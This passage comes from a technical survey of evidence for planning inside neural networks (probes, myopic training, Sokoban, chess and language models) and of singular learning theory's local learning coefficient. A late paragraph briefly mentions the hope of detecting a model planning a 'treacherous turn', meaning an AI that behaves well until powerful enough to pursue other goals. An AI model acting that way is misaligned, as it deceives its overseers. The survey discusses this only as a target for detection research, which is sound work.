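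Dong and colleagues tested six properties: the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement correctly. Small non-linear probes predicted all six, and still beat the baselines on prompts from other datasets. They argue that the probes don't just pick up simple correlations, because the information builds up across the layers. For instance, signals about length and reasoning steps are weak in early layers and peak in the middle. But the researchers leave open whether these representations influence the response.

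Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment to find out. A model read the first sentence of a children's story and wrote a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama 3 8B, the probe did about as well as in the original study. The researchers then copied the last-token activations in every layer from a prompt that had led to a different animal into the run on the first prompt. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original one, although Llama 3 responded more than the Qwen models. There was also little in the sentences that prepared for the animal. Many other animals would fit in "a small, curious fox darted into the garage".

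This shows that what the probe read at the last token was not the main factor in which animal the model chose. The model could still have chosen early, because the rest of the first prompt stayed in place and it could have recovered its original animal from there.

A probe may also succeed because the text already makes some continuations likely. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested this on 2,000 stories written by four open models. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes on the activations predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did, but their advantage over predictors trained on numerical summaries of the preceding text was significant only for the next event.

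Probe accuracy also poorly predicted whether edits would control the models' output. In OLMo, adding the direction for relationship events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered it by 24. In Gemma, where the probes were most accurate overall, both edits lowered the share at higher strengths and often ruined the text. Ma and Rui found a similar mismatch in their rhyme experiments, and it persisted when they used steering vectors instead of patching on three large models.

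The decodability argument is therefore a decisive objection to claims based on probes alone. It is much weaker against the experiments on Sokoban networks and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers edited the network's representation of a future move or word and changed what it did before reaching that point.

### By-products of predicting the next word

At each position in a text, a language model can read its activations from all earlier positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why those activations contain information that helps later. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, training makes the model compute information for later positions even though it is no use for the present token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the present token also happen to be useful later, so the model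 makes no special preparation.

To separate the two, the researchers used "myopic" training. Normally, an error in predicting the tenth word also adjusts how the model processes the first nine. Myopic training blocked those adjustments. Later positions could still read earlier activations, but training no longer improved those activations to help later predictions.

They first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, and has to output

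$$y_n = \begin{cases} x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0,\\[2pt] \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1.\end{cases}$$

The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is useless at position $n$ but may be needed at any of the next ten. With the switch on 30% of the time, normal training reached a scaled loss of 0.003, while myopic training reached 1.03. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26.

The result was very different on ordinary text. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions. Myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Wu and colleagues also tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that pre-caching became more important with size.

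Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, later tested individual features in Gemma 2 2B. They removed each feature $w$ and compared how much the model's predictions changed at later positions and at the next one:

$$Q(w) = \frac{\text{total change in later predictions}}{\text{change in the next prediction}}.$$

A high $Q$ suggests pre-caching. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead, and found that the maps relied less on features with a high $Q$. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning. But this is a correlation across features on general text, so it is weak evidence about whether a model plans in the rarer cases where planning is needed.

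In the same paper, however, Rofin and colleagues found that myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 for tiny models trained on children's stories, a much larger gap than in GPT-2. The amount of look-ahead also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in models trained on artificial grammars, the computation before each output mostly carried information about the next few tokens, but in models trained to find paths it also carried a good deal about later ones. This is a statistical association, so it doesn't show how the models use the information.

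Even if most look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs, some of it could still be planning. The "accountant" feature in Qwen-3 helps the model predict the next word, "an", so training could produce it without pre-caching. It would then be a breadcrumb, but it would still meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. Conversely, pre-caching needn't involve a plan, because the information a model prepares can be about the past. For example, a model can store the previous word at each position so that a later layer can find repeated phrases.

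The by-product argument is therefore strongest against information that doesn't affect the output until much later. It hardly applies to Leela's network or the cheese agent, which start afresh at every move and have no later computation to prepare for. The Sokoban agents do carry information forward, but editing their representation of a later part of the route can change which way they push a box earlier in the route, so the argument is weaker there too.

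### Stored answers

Leela's developers trained its network to reproduce the results of searches, and language models' training text contains many couplets and phrases like "an accountant". Perhaps these networks retrieve solutions, including the later steps, without working anything out.

In general, these networks can't be retrieving whole solutions from memory. Four boxes and four targets can be placed on separate squares of an 8×8 area in about 310 billion ways, even before adding walls, and the Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has only 1.29 million parameters. Chess positions also rarely repeat after the opening.

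A more plausible version is that networks store patterns that apply to many positions. A chess network might learn that a certain knight sacrifice works when a rook can reach the h-file. The pattern would include the square where the rook lands, so patching that square or cutting its link to the knight move would have the effects that Jenner and colleagues found. Their filter excludes only the simplest of these patterns. The mechanism's dependence on particular sequences of landing squares is also consistent with a collection of such patterns.

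Hanna and Ameisen deliberately chose tasks that their language models had probably met in training, which makes it more likely that the models had stored the phrases. The best counterexample is the sum about dogs, because the models are unlikely to have stored "is 1" as a phrase. Small models could work out the answer but still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". Knowing the coming word and using it to choose the verb are therefore separate abilities, and the second appears only in larger models. But the researchers also conclude that these models have learned to plan piecemeal, with different circuits for different tasks, which is partly what we would expect if the models were using stored answers.

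The disagreement is about the size of the stored pieces. A hand-written planner also stores rules, such as where a push will move a box, and plans by chaining them. The Sokoban agent's weights contain rules of about this size. The agent chains them into a route for a new board and drops a branch that hits a wall, so this process can be called both retrieval and planning. Researchers haven't yet shown that Leela's network builds its lines of play from such small steps.

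### Hand-picked inputs

Jenner and colleagues kept about 2.5% of their puzzles, and Cruz's test of competing lines used roughly one puzzle in 6,600. Anthropic's researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. We can't tell from these experiments how often the networks look ahead in ordinary games or text.

Results from selected inputs can still show that a mechanism exists, because the controls use the same inputs. Choosing puzzles with sacrifices doesn't by itself explain why a single attention entry matters so much. Sandmann and colleagues found similar patterns in puzzles that Leela gets wrong, and Taufeeque and colleagues decoded long plans on standard Sokoban levels.

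Selection is more misleading when it favours one side of a comparison. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines that Qwen-3 had written and had the model finish them without steering. It reached the original rhyme almost every time from the original lines, but only about 60% of the time from lines it had written while being steered towards another rhyme. As Hanna and Ameisen note, the near-perfect score on the original lines was almost guaranteed, because they had kept only couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the original lines set up their rhymes.

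### Goals and plans as the observer's labels

When a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measurement can settle such questions objectively, because the answer depends on how the observer describes goals and agents.

They argue that looking inside the mouse does not solve the problem either. Very different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit of cheese, so a probe that works on one system may fail on another. Part of the goal may also lie outside the agent. A mouse that searches only for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese.

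They support this with a small experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. Their probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because they acknowledge that better probes might have succeeded, and the experiment didn't examine activations or an agent that acts over time. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful when researchers are open about their assumptions.

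The grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues show how the problem arises in practice. GPT-OSS-20B received a complete grid as text and had to reach a goal square. In some grids, the researchers added a key that opened nothing. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Its moves are consistent with having one goal and getting distracted, but also with having a second, weaker goal of collecting keys.

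The researchers also decoded a map from the agent's activations before it began its written reasoning. A non-linear probe identified the contents of about 70% of cells, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The map often marked several cells near the true position as the agent or the goal. If this map had been accurate, 74% of the agent's wrong moves on 11×11 grids and 48% on 7×7 grids would have been right. The researchers suggest that many of the errors come from an inaccurate internal map rather than the lack of a goal.

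That interpretation is uncertain because, with only four possible moves, some wrong moves will match the decoded map by chance. At every grid size, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid at least slightly better than they fitted the decoded map. The map may be an imprecise reading of what the agent knows rather than the information it acts on.

The decoded plans raise the same doubt. In the February 2026 version of the study, a probe predicted the next move correctly 40% of the time before the reasoning and 54% after it. For the next four moves together, accuracy fell from 13% to 9%, and beyond about eight moves it was close to zero both before and after. The researchers interpret this as a shift from longer plans towards the immediate move, but they say causal links have yet to be established.

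This objection applies less to plans than to goals, at least when the plans are specific. "The agent will push a box down from this square" predicts later moves and can turn out to be false. Observers who disagree about whether a Sokoban agent wants the boxes on their targets can still agree on whether an edit made it take the longer route. Words like "evaluate" and "compare" still leave room for interpretation. Researchers need to define them before looking at the results, because the definition determines whether two directions that suppress each other count as a comparison of plans.

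### How the four kinds of network compare

These arguments are weakest against the evidence from the Sokoban agents, which includes edits to future steps, tests on randomly generated levels, and rules in the weights that explain how a route forms. The main doubt is whether ruling out blocked routes and letting two routes compete counts as evaluating them.

Leela's network comes second. Ablations counter the decodability argument, and the by-product argument hardly applies. But the problems of stored patterns and selected inputs compound each other, because most of the filtered puzzles follow the typical sequence of a sacrifice, which the network might have stored as a pattern.

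The evidence from language models ranks third, and its strength varies widely between models. The Haiku result, where changing the planned rhyme also changed the words before it, may be nearly as strong as the chess evidence, but it comes from a small number of poems. Qwen-3's choice of "an" withstands most of the objections but involves planning only one word ahead. The evidence from response attributes and from the grid agent's decoded moves still depends mainly on probes.

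The maze agent ranks last as evidence of planning, even though its evidence is causal. Changing the target's location in the agent's activations often changes where the agent goes, so the target representation is unlikely to be a by-product or an artifact of the probe. But a stored rule for approaching targets would explain that result as well as a plan would, and nobody has found a representation of the agent's route.

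## The case that loss geometry around the weights reveals structure

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers suspected that a network stored something specific, such as routes, rhymes or landing squares, and looked for it in the activations. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, starts instead from how freely the weights can change before the loss gets noticeably worse.

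### Counting the nearly equally good weights

A network with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$ has its lowest loss at $w = 0$. The weights with loss below $\epsilon$ lie between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$ instead, they lie between $-\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\epsilon^{1/4}$. When $\epsilon$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the width of the first range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but the width of the second shrinks only from 0.63 to 0.2.

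The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent in this relationship, so it is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. For a network with many weights, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near the trained weights $w^*$ whose loss exceeds the loss at $w^*$ by less than $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

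where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number. The logarithm disappears when $m$ is 1.

Statisticians call a minimum regular if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, as in $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$. The acceptable weights then fill a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $\epsilon^{1/2}$. Its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so the LLC is $d/2$, and each weight contributes 1/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. Neural networks can have an LLC far below $d/2$, because many changes to their weights cancel out or make no difference.

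The LLC doesn't measure how steep the loss is. A loss of $100w^2$ is steeper than $w^2$, but the acceptable range shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ for both, and the extra steepness only changes $c$.

The LLC also depends on the data. The toy Sokoban network has two weights, but only their sum matters on the corridor board. If we trained it to push with a particular probability on that board alone, the acceptable weights would form a strip along a line, and the LLC would be 1/2. Training it on ordinary boards as well would determine both weights and raise the LLC to 1.

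*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets the LLC, $\lambda$, as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that are twice as accurate, because halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that the LLC also affects how efficiently a certain code can describe data using the model. This is why researchers treat the LLC as a measure of a solution's complexity.

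### Why a simpler but worse solution can win

Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, rather than choosing one. After $n$ training examples, that probability is proportional to the prior probability times $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the average loss. The total probability around a solution therefore depends on how low its loss is and on how many nearby settings have almost as low a loss.

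Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contribute very little. The volume of the remaining settings is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, so the region's total probability is roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n.$$

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.51 and an LLC of 20, while a complex one has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 30.

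| Training examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 510 + 138 = 648 | 500 + 207 = 707 |
| 20,000 | 10,200 + 198 = 10,398 | 10,000 + 297 = 10,297 |

With 1,000 examples, the simple solution is favoured even though it is less accurate. The complex one overtakes it at about 9,100 examples, because the penalty for higher loss grows in proportion to $n$ while the penalty for complexity grows only with $\log n$. *Patterning* (2026) points out that if the two solutions had the same loss, the LLC alone would determine which is favoured.

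The formula omits smaller terms, which can matter when $n$ is small. It also describes Bayesian inference, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts one setting of the weights step by step. The theory doesn't establish that gradient descent makes the same trade-off, so researchers have to test this by experiment.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can directly measure the volume of acceptable weights in a network with millions of them. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises. They draw the samples from the distribution

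$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second favours weights close to $w^*$. To draw from this distribution, the researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). They start at $w^*$ and take many small steps. Each step moves the weights downhill on the loss for a small batch of data, pulls them back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise.

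After discarding the early steps, the researchers average the loss over the remaining draws. If $\bar L$ is this average and $L^*$ is the loss at $w^*$, the estimate is the rise in loss multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,(\bar L - L^*).$$

The one-weight examples show why this works. If we ignore the pull towards $w^*$, the average rise in loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the expected values of 1/2 and 1/4.

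The researchers have to choose $\beta$, $\gamma$, the step size, the batch size and the number of draws. Lau and colleagues follow the theory in setting $\beta$ to $1/\log n$, but $\gamma$, the strength of the pull, has no such formula. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the draws should cover the whole minimum around $w^*$ without reaching neighbouring minima.

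Too strong a pull distorts the result. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, calculate that a single direction with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}\mu w^2$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. If $\gamma$ equals $n\beta\mu$, this is 1/4, the value that we would expect for $w^4$. In practice, then, the estimate can depend on steepness even though the LLC itself doesn't.

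Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where theory gives the true LLC, and found it accurate. They also applied it to an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the training losses fell to about zero. The LLC therefore differed between networks with nearly the same training loss.

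The true LLC of a transformer is generally unknown. The theory also assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, which is unlikely for a checkpoint saved partway through training. Estimates at such checkpoints can be negative, although a true LLC can't be.

### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout training to find when a network's internal structure changes. They trained a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads. They divided its training into five stages at the points where the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for what had changed during each stage.

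| Training steps | Main change during the stage |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which tokens usually follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads start to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

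An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. If "Ada" appears again after "Ada Lovelace", the model can predict "Lovelace" without having learned the name in training. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came before it. The induction head then finds the position whose previous token was "Ada" and copies the token there. The third and fourth stages therefore correspond to the two parts of this circuit.

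The second model had about 50,000 weights and learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples and always predict zero, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. The estimated LLC then fell substantially until step 320,000. Meanwhile, the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many of the weights in its final normalization layer went to zero. Its output also stopped depending on many other weights, and the researchers suggest this explains part of the fall in the LLC.

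These results are good evidence that the LLC can reveal changes that nobody specified in advance. Other training runs went through similar stages, and standard curvature measures didn't show clear boundaries between stages in the regression model. But the stages are long and the researchers checked many possible changes, so they were likely to find a change in most stages. They also call for further work on whether the changes in geometry and structure are causally linked.

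The theory also explains rises in the LLC better than falls. The free energy formula explains how a network might move to a more accurate and more complex solution, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation of the stages where the LLC falls is an open problem. They also expect only large changes to show up in the LLC of a whole network.

### A general solution that appears and then fades

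Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tested whether the trade-off in the free energy formula could explain the order in which a network learns two known solutions. They gave transformers sequences of 16 examples, each with an input $x$ of eight numbers and an output $y$. In every sequence, $y$ was a weighted sum of the eight numbers plus noise. The eight multipliers defined a task, and each training run drew its tasks from a fixed list of $M$.

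A model can solve this problem by memorising the list and working out which task fits the examples, or by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for tasks outside the list. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but this advantage shrinks as the list grows.

The researchers trained models with 2.65 million weights on lists of up to 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited number of tasks. With 128 tasks or fewer, the fully trained models behaved as if they had memorised the list. With 362 or more, they behaved like ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the models first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. Their loss on new tasks fell, then rose again as they specialised in the tasks on the list.

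The free energy formula would explain this if memorising had the lower loss but ridge regression had the lower LLC. Training would then favour ridge regression at first and memorising later. The researchers checked this by estimating the LLC of the fully trained models. The LLC of models that memorised increased with the number of tasks, and it overtook the LLC of ridge regression at around the number of tasks where the temporary solution began to appear.

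This is a stronger test than matching stages to changes, because the theory predicted how the two LLCs should compare. However, the researchers measured fully trained models, not the ones passing through the temporary solution. The LLC of the memorising models also unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks. According to the formula, even the models with long lists should eventually memorise them, but those models kept using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues couldn't determine whether they lacked capacity, needed more training or followed a different rule from Bayesian inference.

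### Refined coefficients for single attention heads

A single LLC for a whole network can show that something changed but not where. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrow the measurement. To get a weight-refined LLC, they vary only the weights in one component, such as an attention head. To get a data-refined LLC, they calculate the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code. They can also do both at once.

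They studied the same kind of two-layer language model as Hoogland and colleagues, with eight heads in each layer, and used other methods to classify the heads. Some attended to the current or previous token, and some were induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads because removing one mostly harmed the prediction of common token sequences.

The weight-refined LLCs of the heads were similar early in training and then diverged. A clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their LLC curves, and the groups matched the types the researchers had identified. In the second layer, the heads with the highest values had memorised the most sequences, while induction and bracket-matching heads had lower values. A high LLC is therefore not a sign of a sophisticated algorithm. An agent that had memorised many rules of thumb could have a higher LLC than one with a compact planning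 procedure.

Changing the data gave more specific information about the heads. Code contains many repeated names and symbols, so the researchers predicted that the values for induction heads would rise on code and the values for heads that had memorised other sequences would fall. Both predictions were correct. The two induction heads had almost the same value on general text, but one had a much higher value on code. The researchers then removed each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these more often involved punctuation and special characters.

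The refined LLCs also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit they hadn't known about. They generated text with a one-layer model, which can learn only simple token sequences, and used that text to measure how much information the heads held about such sequences. Partway through training, this measure began to fall in the first layer's multigram heads while still rising in the second layer, which suggested that the first-layer heads were taking on a new role. Further ablations showed that heads in the two layers had begun to work together on patterns such as nested brackets.

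This is the best example here of geometry contributing to a discovery rather than confirming a known result. After this first step, the researchers still needed ablations and examples of affected text to work out what the heads were doing. They can't guarantee that the estimated values are accurate, but they are more confident that a head with a higher estimate has a higher true value.

### How a component responds to a change in data

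Choosing one dataset at a time still requires some idea of what to look for. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how each attention head responds to many small changes in the data, and they call this response a susceptibility. It is closely related to how fast a head's refined LLC changes as the training data shifts slightly towards another kind of text.

The researchers don't have to retrain the network to measure it. They sample weights near the trained ones, much as they do for the LLC. For head $C$ and a token $y$ that follows text $x$, they calculate

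$$\chi^C_{(x,y)} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\; \ell_{(x,y)} - L\right),$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only the weights of $C$ change, $\ell_{(x,y)}$ is the loss on that token and $L$ is the average loss. If changes to a head that harm the model overall also make the token less likely, the susceptibility tends to be negative. The researchers conclude that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head works against it. They make this comparison after subtracting each head's average value.

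They applied the method to the 3-million-weight language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. This gave a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the table's variation.

The strongest pattern was almost the same for every head and mainly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads in the induction circuit, which had positive values, from the other 11, which had negative values. The same split appeared in all four training runs that the researchers examined.

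Chance is unlikely to produce the same circuit in four runs. But the researchers already knew which heads belonged to the circuit, and without that knowledge they would have found it harder to tell that such a small pattern was important. The third pattern was related to bracket matching but corresponded less clearly to known heads.

Susceptibilities correlated very little with how much removing a head changed each token's loss. They may therefore capture information that ablation misses, but ablation can't confirm them token by token. Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality the method's main limitation.

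### The proponents' claim

The researchers behind most of this work see these results as part of a larger argument. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue that patterns in the training data shape the geometry of the loss. In their account, this geometry influences the path training takes and so determines which internal structures form, and those structures determine how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

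Researchers who make this case worry that two networks can perform equally well in training but work differently inside and behave differently later. Tests on familiar inputs wouldn't distinguish them. Most methods for making AI systems behave as intended change the training data or the feedback, so in this view they affect internal structure only indirectly.

Under the free energy formula, Bayesian inference with limited data could favour a solution that behaves badly in some situations, even if the training data perfectly specify the behaviour that developers want. This could happen if the bad solution is simpler and only slightly less accurate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. It applies to real training only if gradient descent makes a similar trade-off, and their main evidence that it does is the regression experiment by Carroll and colleagues.

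They propose two lines of research. One would use the theory to read a model's internal structure, and the other to choose training data that produce a desired structure. They note that reinforcement learning makes the problem harder, because an agent's actions affect the data it learns from. Elliott and colleagues have since extended the theory to agents that learn from reward.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers may need such a theory even though they have made a great deal of progress by trial and error. They point out that early engineers also built steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures and temperatures. They accept that networks may be too complicated to understand as well as safety requires, but argue that recent progress in interpretability makes it worth trying.

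Some researchers hope to eventually use singular learning theory to detect dangerous plans. Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of the research organisation Timaeus, told Daniel Filan in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* that one question for the field is "can you detect that the model is planning to execute a treacherous turn?" A treacherous turn is when an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue other goals. Hoogland described this as a question to answer "someday" with better theory and tools. So far, researchers have used these methods to identify much simpler structures, such as induction heads and bracket-matching circuits.

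### Larger models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to larger networks. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and found that the groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. According to Ji and colleagues, others have applied LLC and susceptibility methods to a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model and a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to reduce biases in reward models.

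Ji and colleagues checked what geometric measurements of a large model mean by comparing them with a circuit they had identified by other methods. They used Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks, and gave it strings of nested brackets to complete. They used ablations and other interventions to assign roles to 26 of these 144 components. Some components track which brackets are still open. Removing the directions that store this information reduced accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

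In the fully trained model, removing components with higher estimated LLCs tended to change the model's predictions more. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The researchers then compared geometry and ablation effects across all 154 public checkpoints, using a simpler measure of geometry, the total curvature of the loss for each component. Changes in a component's curvature from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's ablation effect with the median for the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend that the components share, rather than what each one does.

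Ji and colleagues also tested a measure closer to the LLC, which roughly counts the directions in which a component's weights can't change freely, and found it more specific to each component. Changes in this measure had a median correlation of 0.47 with changes in the ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. They explain that the circuit's components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained. Similarly, changing the loss from $w^2$ to $100w^2$ makes the weight matter more but leaves the LLC at 1/2.

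The agreement in the fully trained model also depended on the data. The correlation between LLC and ablation effect was 0.64 on the artificial strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the circuit.

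## Whether weight geometry could confirm a planning circuit

A second measurement confirms a finding only if it would probably have come out differently had the finding been wrong. Suppose that researchers have used probes and ablation to identify a planning circuit and are 70% confident that they are right. They then apply a geometric test, which comes out positive for 80% of real planning circuits but also for 40% of the groups of weights that researchers have mistaken for one. These figures are invented. If the result is positive, the probability that the circuit is real becomes

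$$\frac{0.7\times 0.8}{0.7\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.4}=\frac{0.56}{0.68}\approx 0.82.$$

The test raised their confidence from 70% to 82%. If its false-alarm rate had been 10% instead of 40%, their confidence would have risen to 95%. A negative result from the original test would have lowered their confidence to 44%.

The false-alarm rate has to reflect the mistakes that probes and ablation actually lead to. For example, erasing some channels might ruin an agent's play because they record where the walls are, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the channels hold a plan. Changing the weights behind those channels would also ruin the agent's play, so the geometric test would tend to support the same wrong conclusion. If the false-alarm rate in such cases were 70%, a positive result would raise the researchers' confidence only to 73%.

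There is a mathematical reason to expect shared errors like this. Ji and colleagues point out that changing a component's weights affects the rest of the network only through the component's output. Inserting the same change in output into the original network produces exactly the same predictions. Geometric measurements therefore summarise the effects of many small interventions on activations. If ablation has already shown that a component matters, a geometric measurement that shows the same thing adds little evidence.

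### What one number leaves out

The LLC of a whole network doesn't show what the network's solution does. We also can't predict whether planning should raise or lower the LLC, because planning could be simpler than hundreds of rules of thumb but more complex than a handful.

Whether planning is a simpler solution than rules of thumb could depend on the training data. In the regression experiments by Carroll and colleagues, memorising was the more complex solution only when there were enough tasks. By analogy, planning might be simpler than rules of thumb only for an agent that trains on many kinds of level.

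Experiments have linked new structure or better behaviour to both increases and decreases in the LLC. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports that the LLC of a small transformer fell as its attention heads specialised. In the grid agents that Elliott and colleagues trained, the LLC rose whenever the policy improved sharply, but later fell slowly while the policy hardly changed.

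A 2026 forum post describes a more direct test on toy networks. Each network had to compress a set of rarely active features into two numbers. In the textbook account, training plateaus and then jumps to a better solution, and the effective rank of the weights (roughly, how many dimensions the network uses) rises from about 1.81 to 2.00. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings followed this pattern. In runs with a clean jump, the local learning coefficient (LLC) was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

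The post also examined a setting with less sparse data, in which no such transition occurs. The LLC drifted about three times as much there as in the standard setting. A test that responds this strongly without a transition has a high false-alarm rate. In the standard setting, the features appeared around step 700, well before the jump, but the LLC responded only to the jump. Some difference between the two settings is expected because the LLC depends on the data, and these networks are far simpler than a Sokoban agent. The post recommends using the LLC only together with other indicators.

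### Estimates that depend on the sampler

The LLC estimate can depend on how far the sampler moves from the trained weights. Carroll and colleagues tried a range of step sizes and looked for a plateau in the estimate. Lau and colleagues lost some runs because the sampler became unstable.

According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the standard sampler can produce plausible but inaccurate estimates without any obvious warning. A version that adapts its step size to each weight worked over a wider range of settings and failed visibly when the steps were too large, which is less harmful than producing a wrong estimate that looks right.

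Ji and colleagues found a much worse problem in Pythia-1B. They ran the sampler with standard settings on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints each. It moved the weights by about three to seven times their typical size, and no run ended with the model still making nearly the same predictions. At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, because the sampler had in effect trained the model further on the test strings. When the pull toward the original weights was strong enough to keep the sampler near them, the loss had almost no effect on where it went. For their main measurements, they therefore used other sampling methods and checked that the model's predictions stayed nearly the same.

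Even with a sampler that worked, the result depended on the scale of the changes to the weights. With changes scaled to the typical size of the weights concerned, the correlation between LLC and ablation effect was 0.64 on artificial strings and 0.16 on natural text. With changes of the same absolute size for all weights, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. On the artificial strings, the LLC estimates from the scaled changes also ranked the components almost exactly as the total curvature of the loss did, with a correlation of 0.997, so they added almost nothing to that simpler measure.

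The Sokoban agent has several hundred times fewer weights than Pythia-1B, so the sampler may behave better on it. But Elliott and colleagues warn that when an agent learns from reward, the sampler may find weights that play better than the trained ones. It may also move to weights that play no better than a generic policy. Regret can't rise much above that policy's level, so the estimate would contain little information about the trained agent. If the sampler stays too close to the trained weights, noise hides the differences in regret.

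### What critics of the theory dispute

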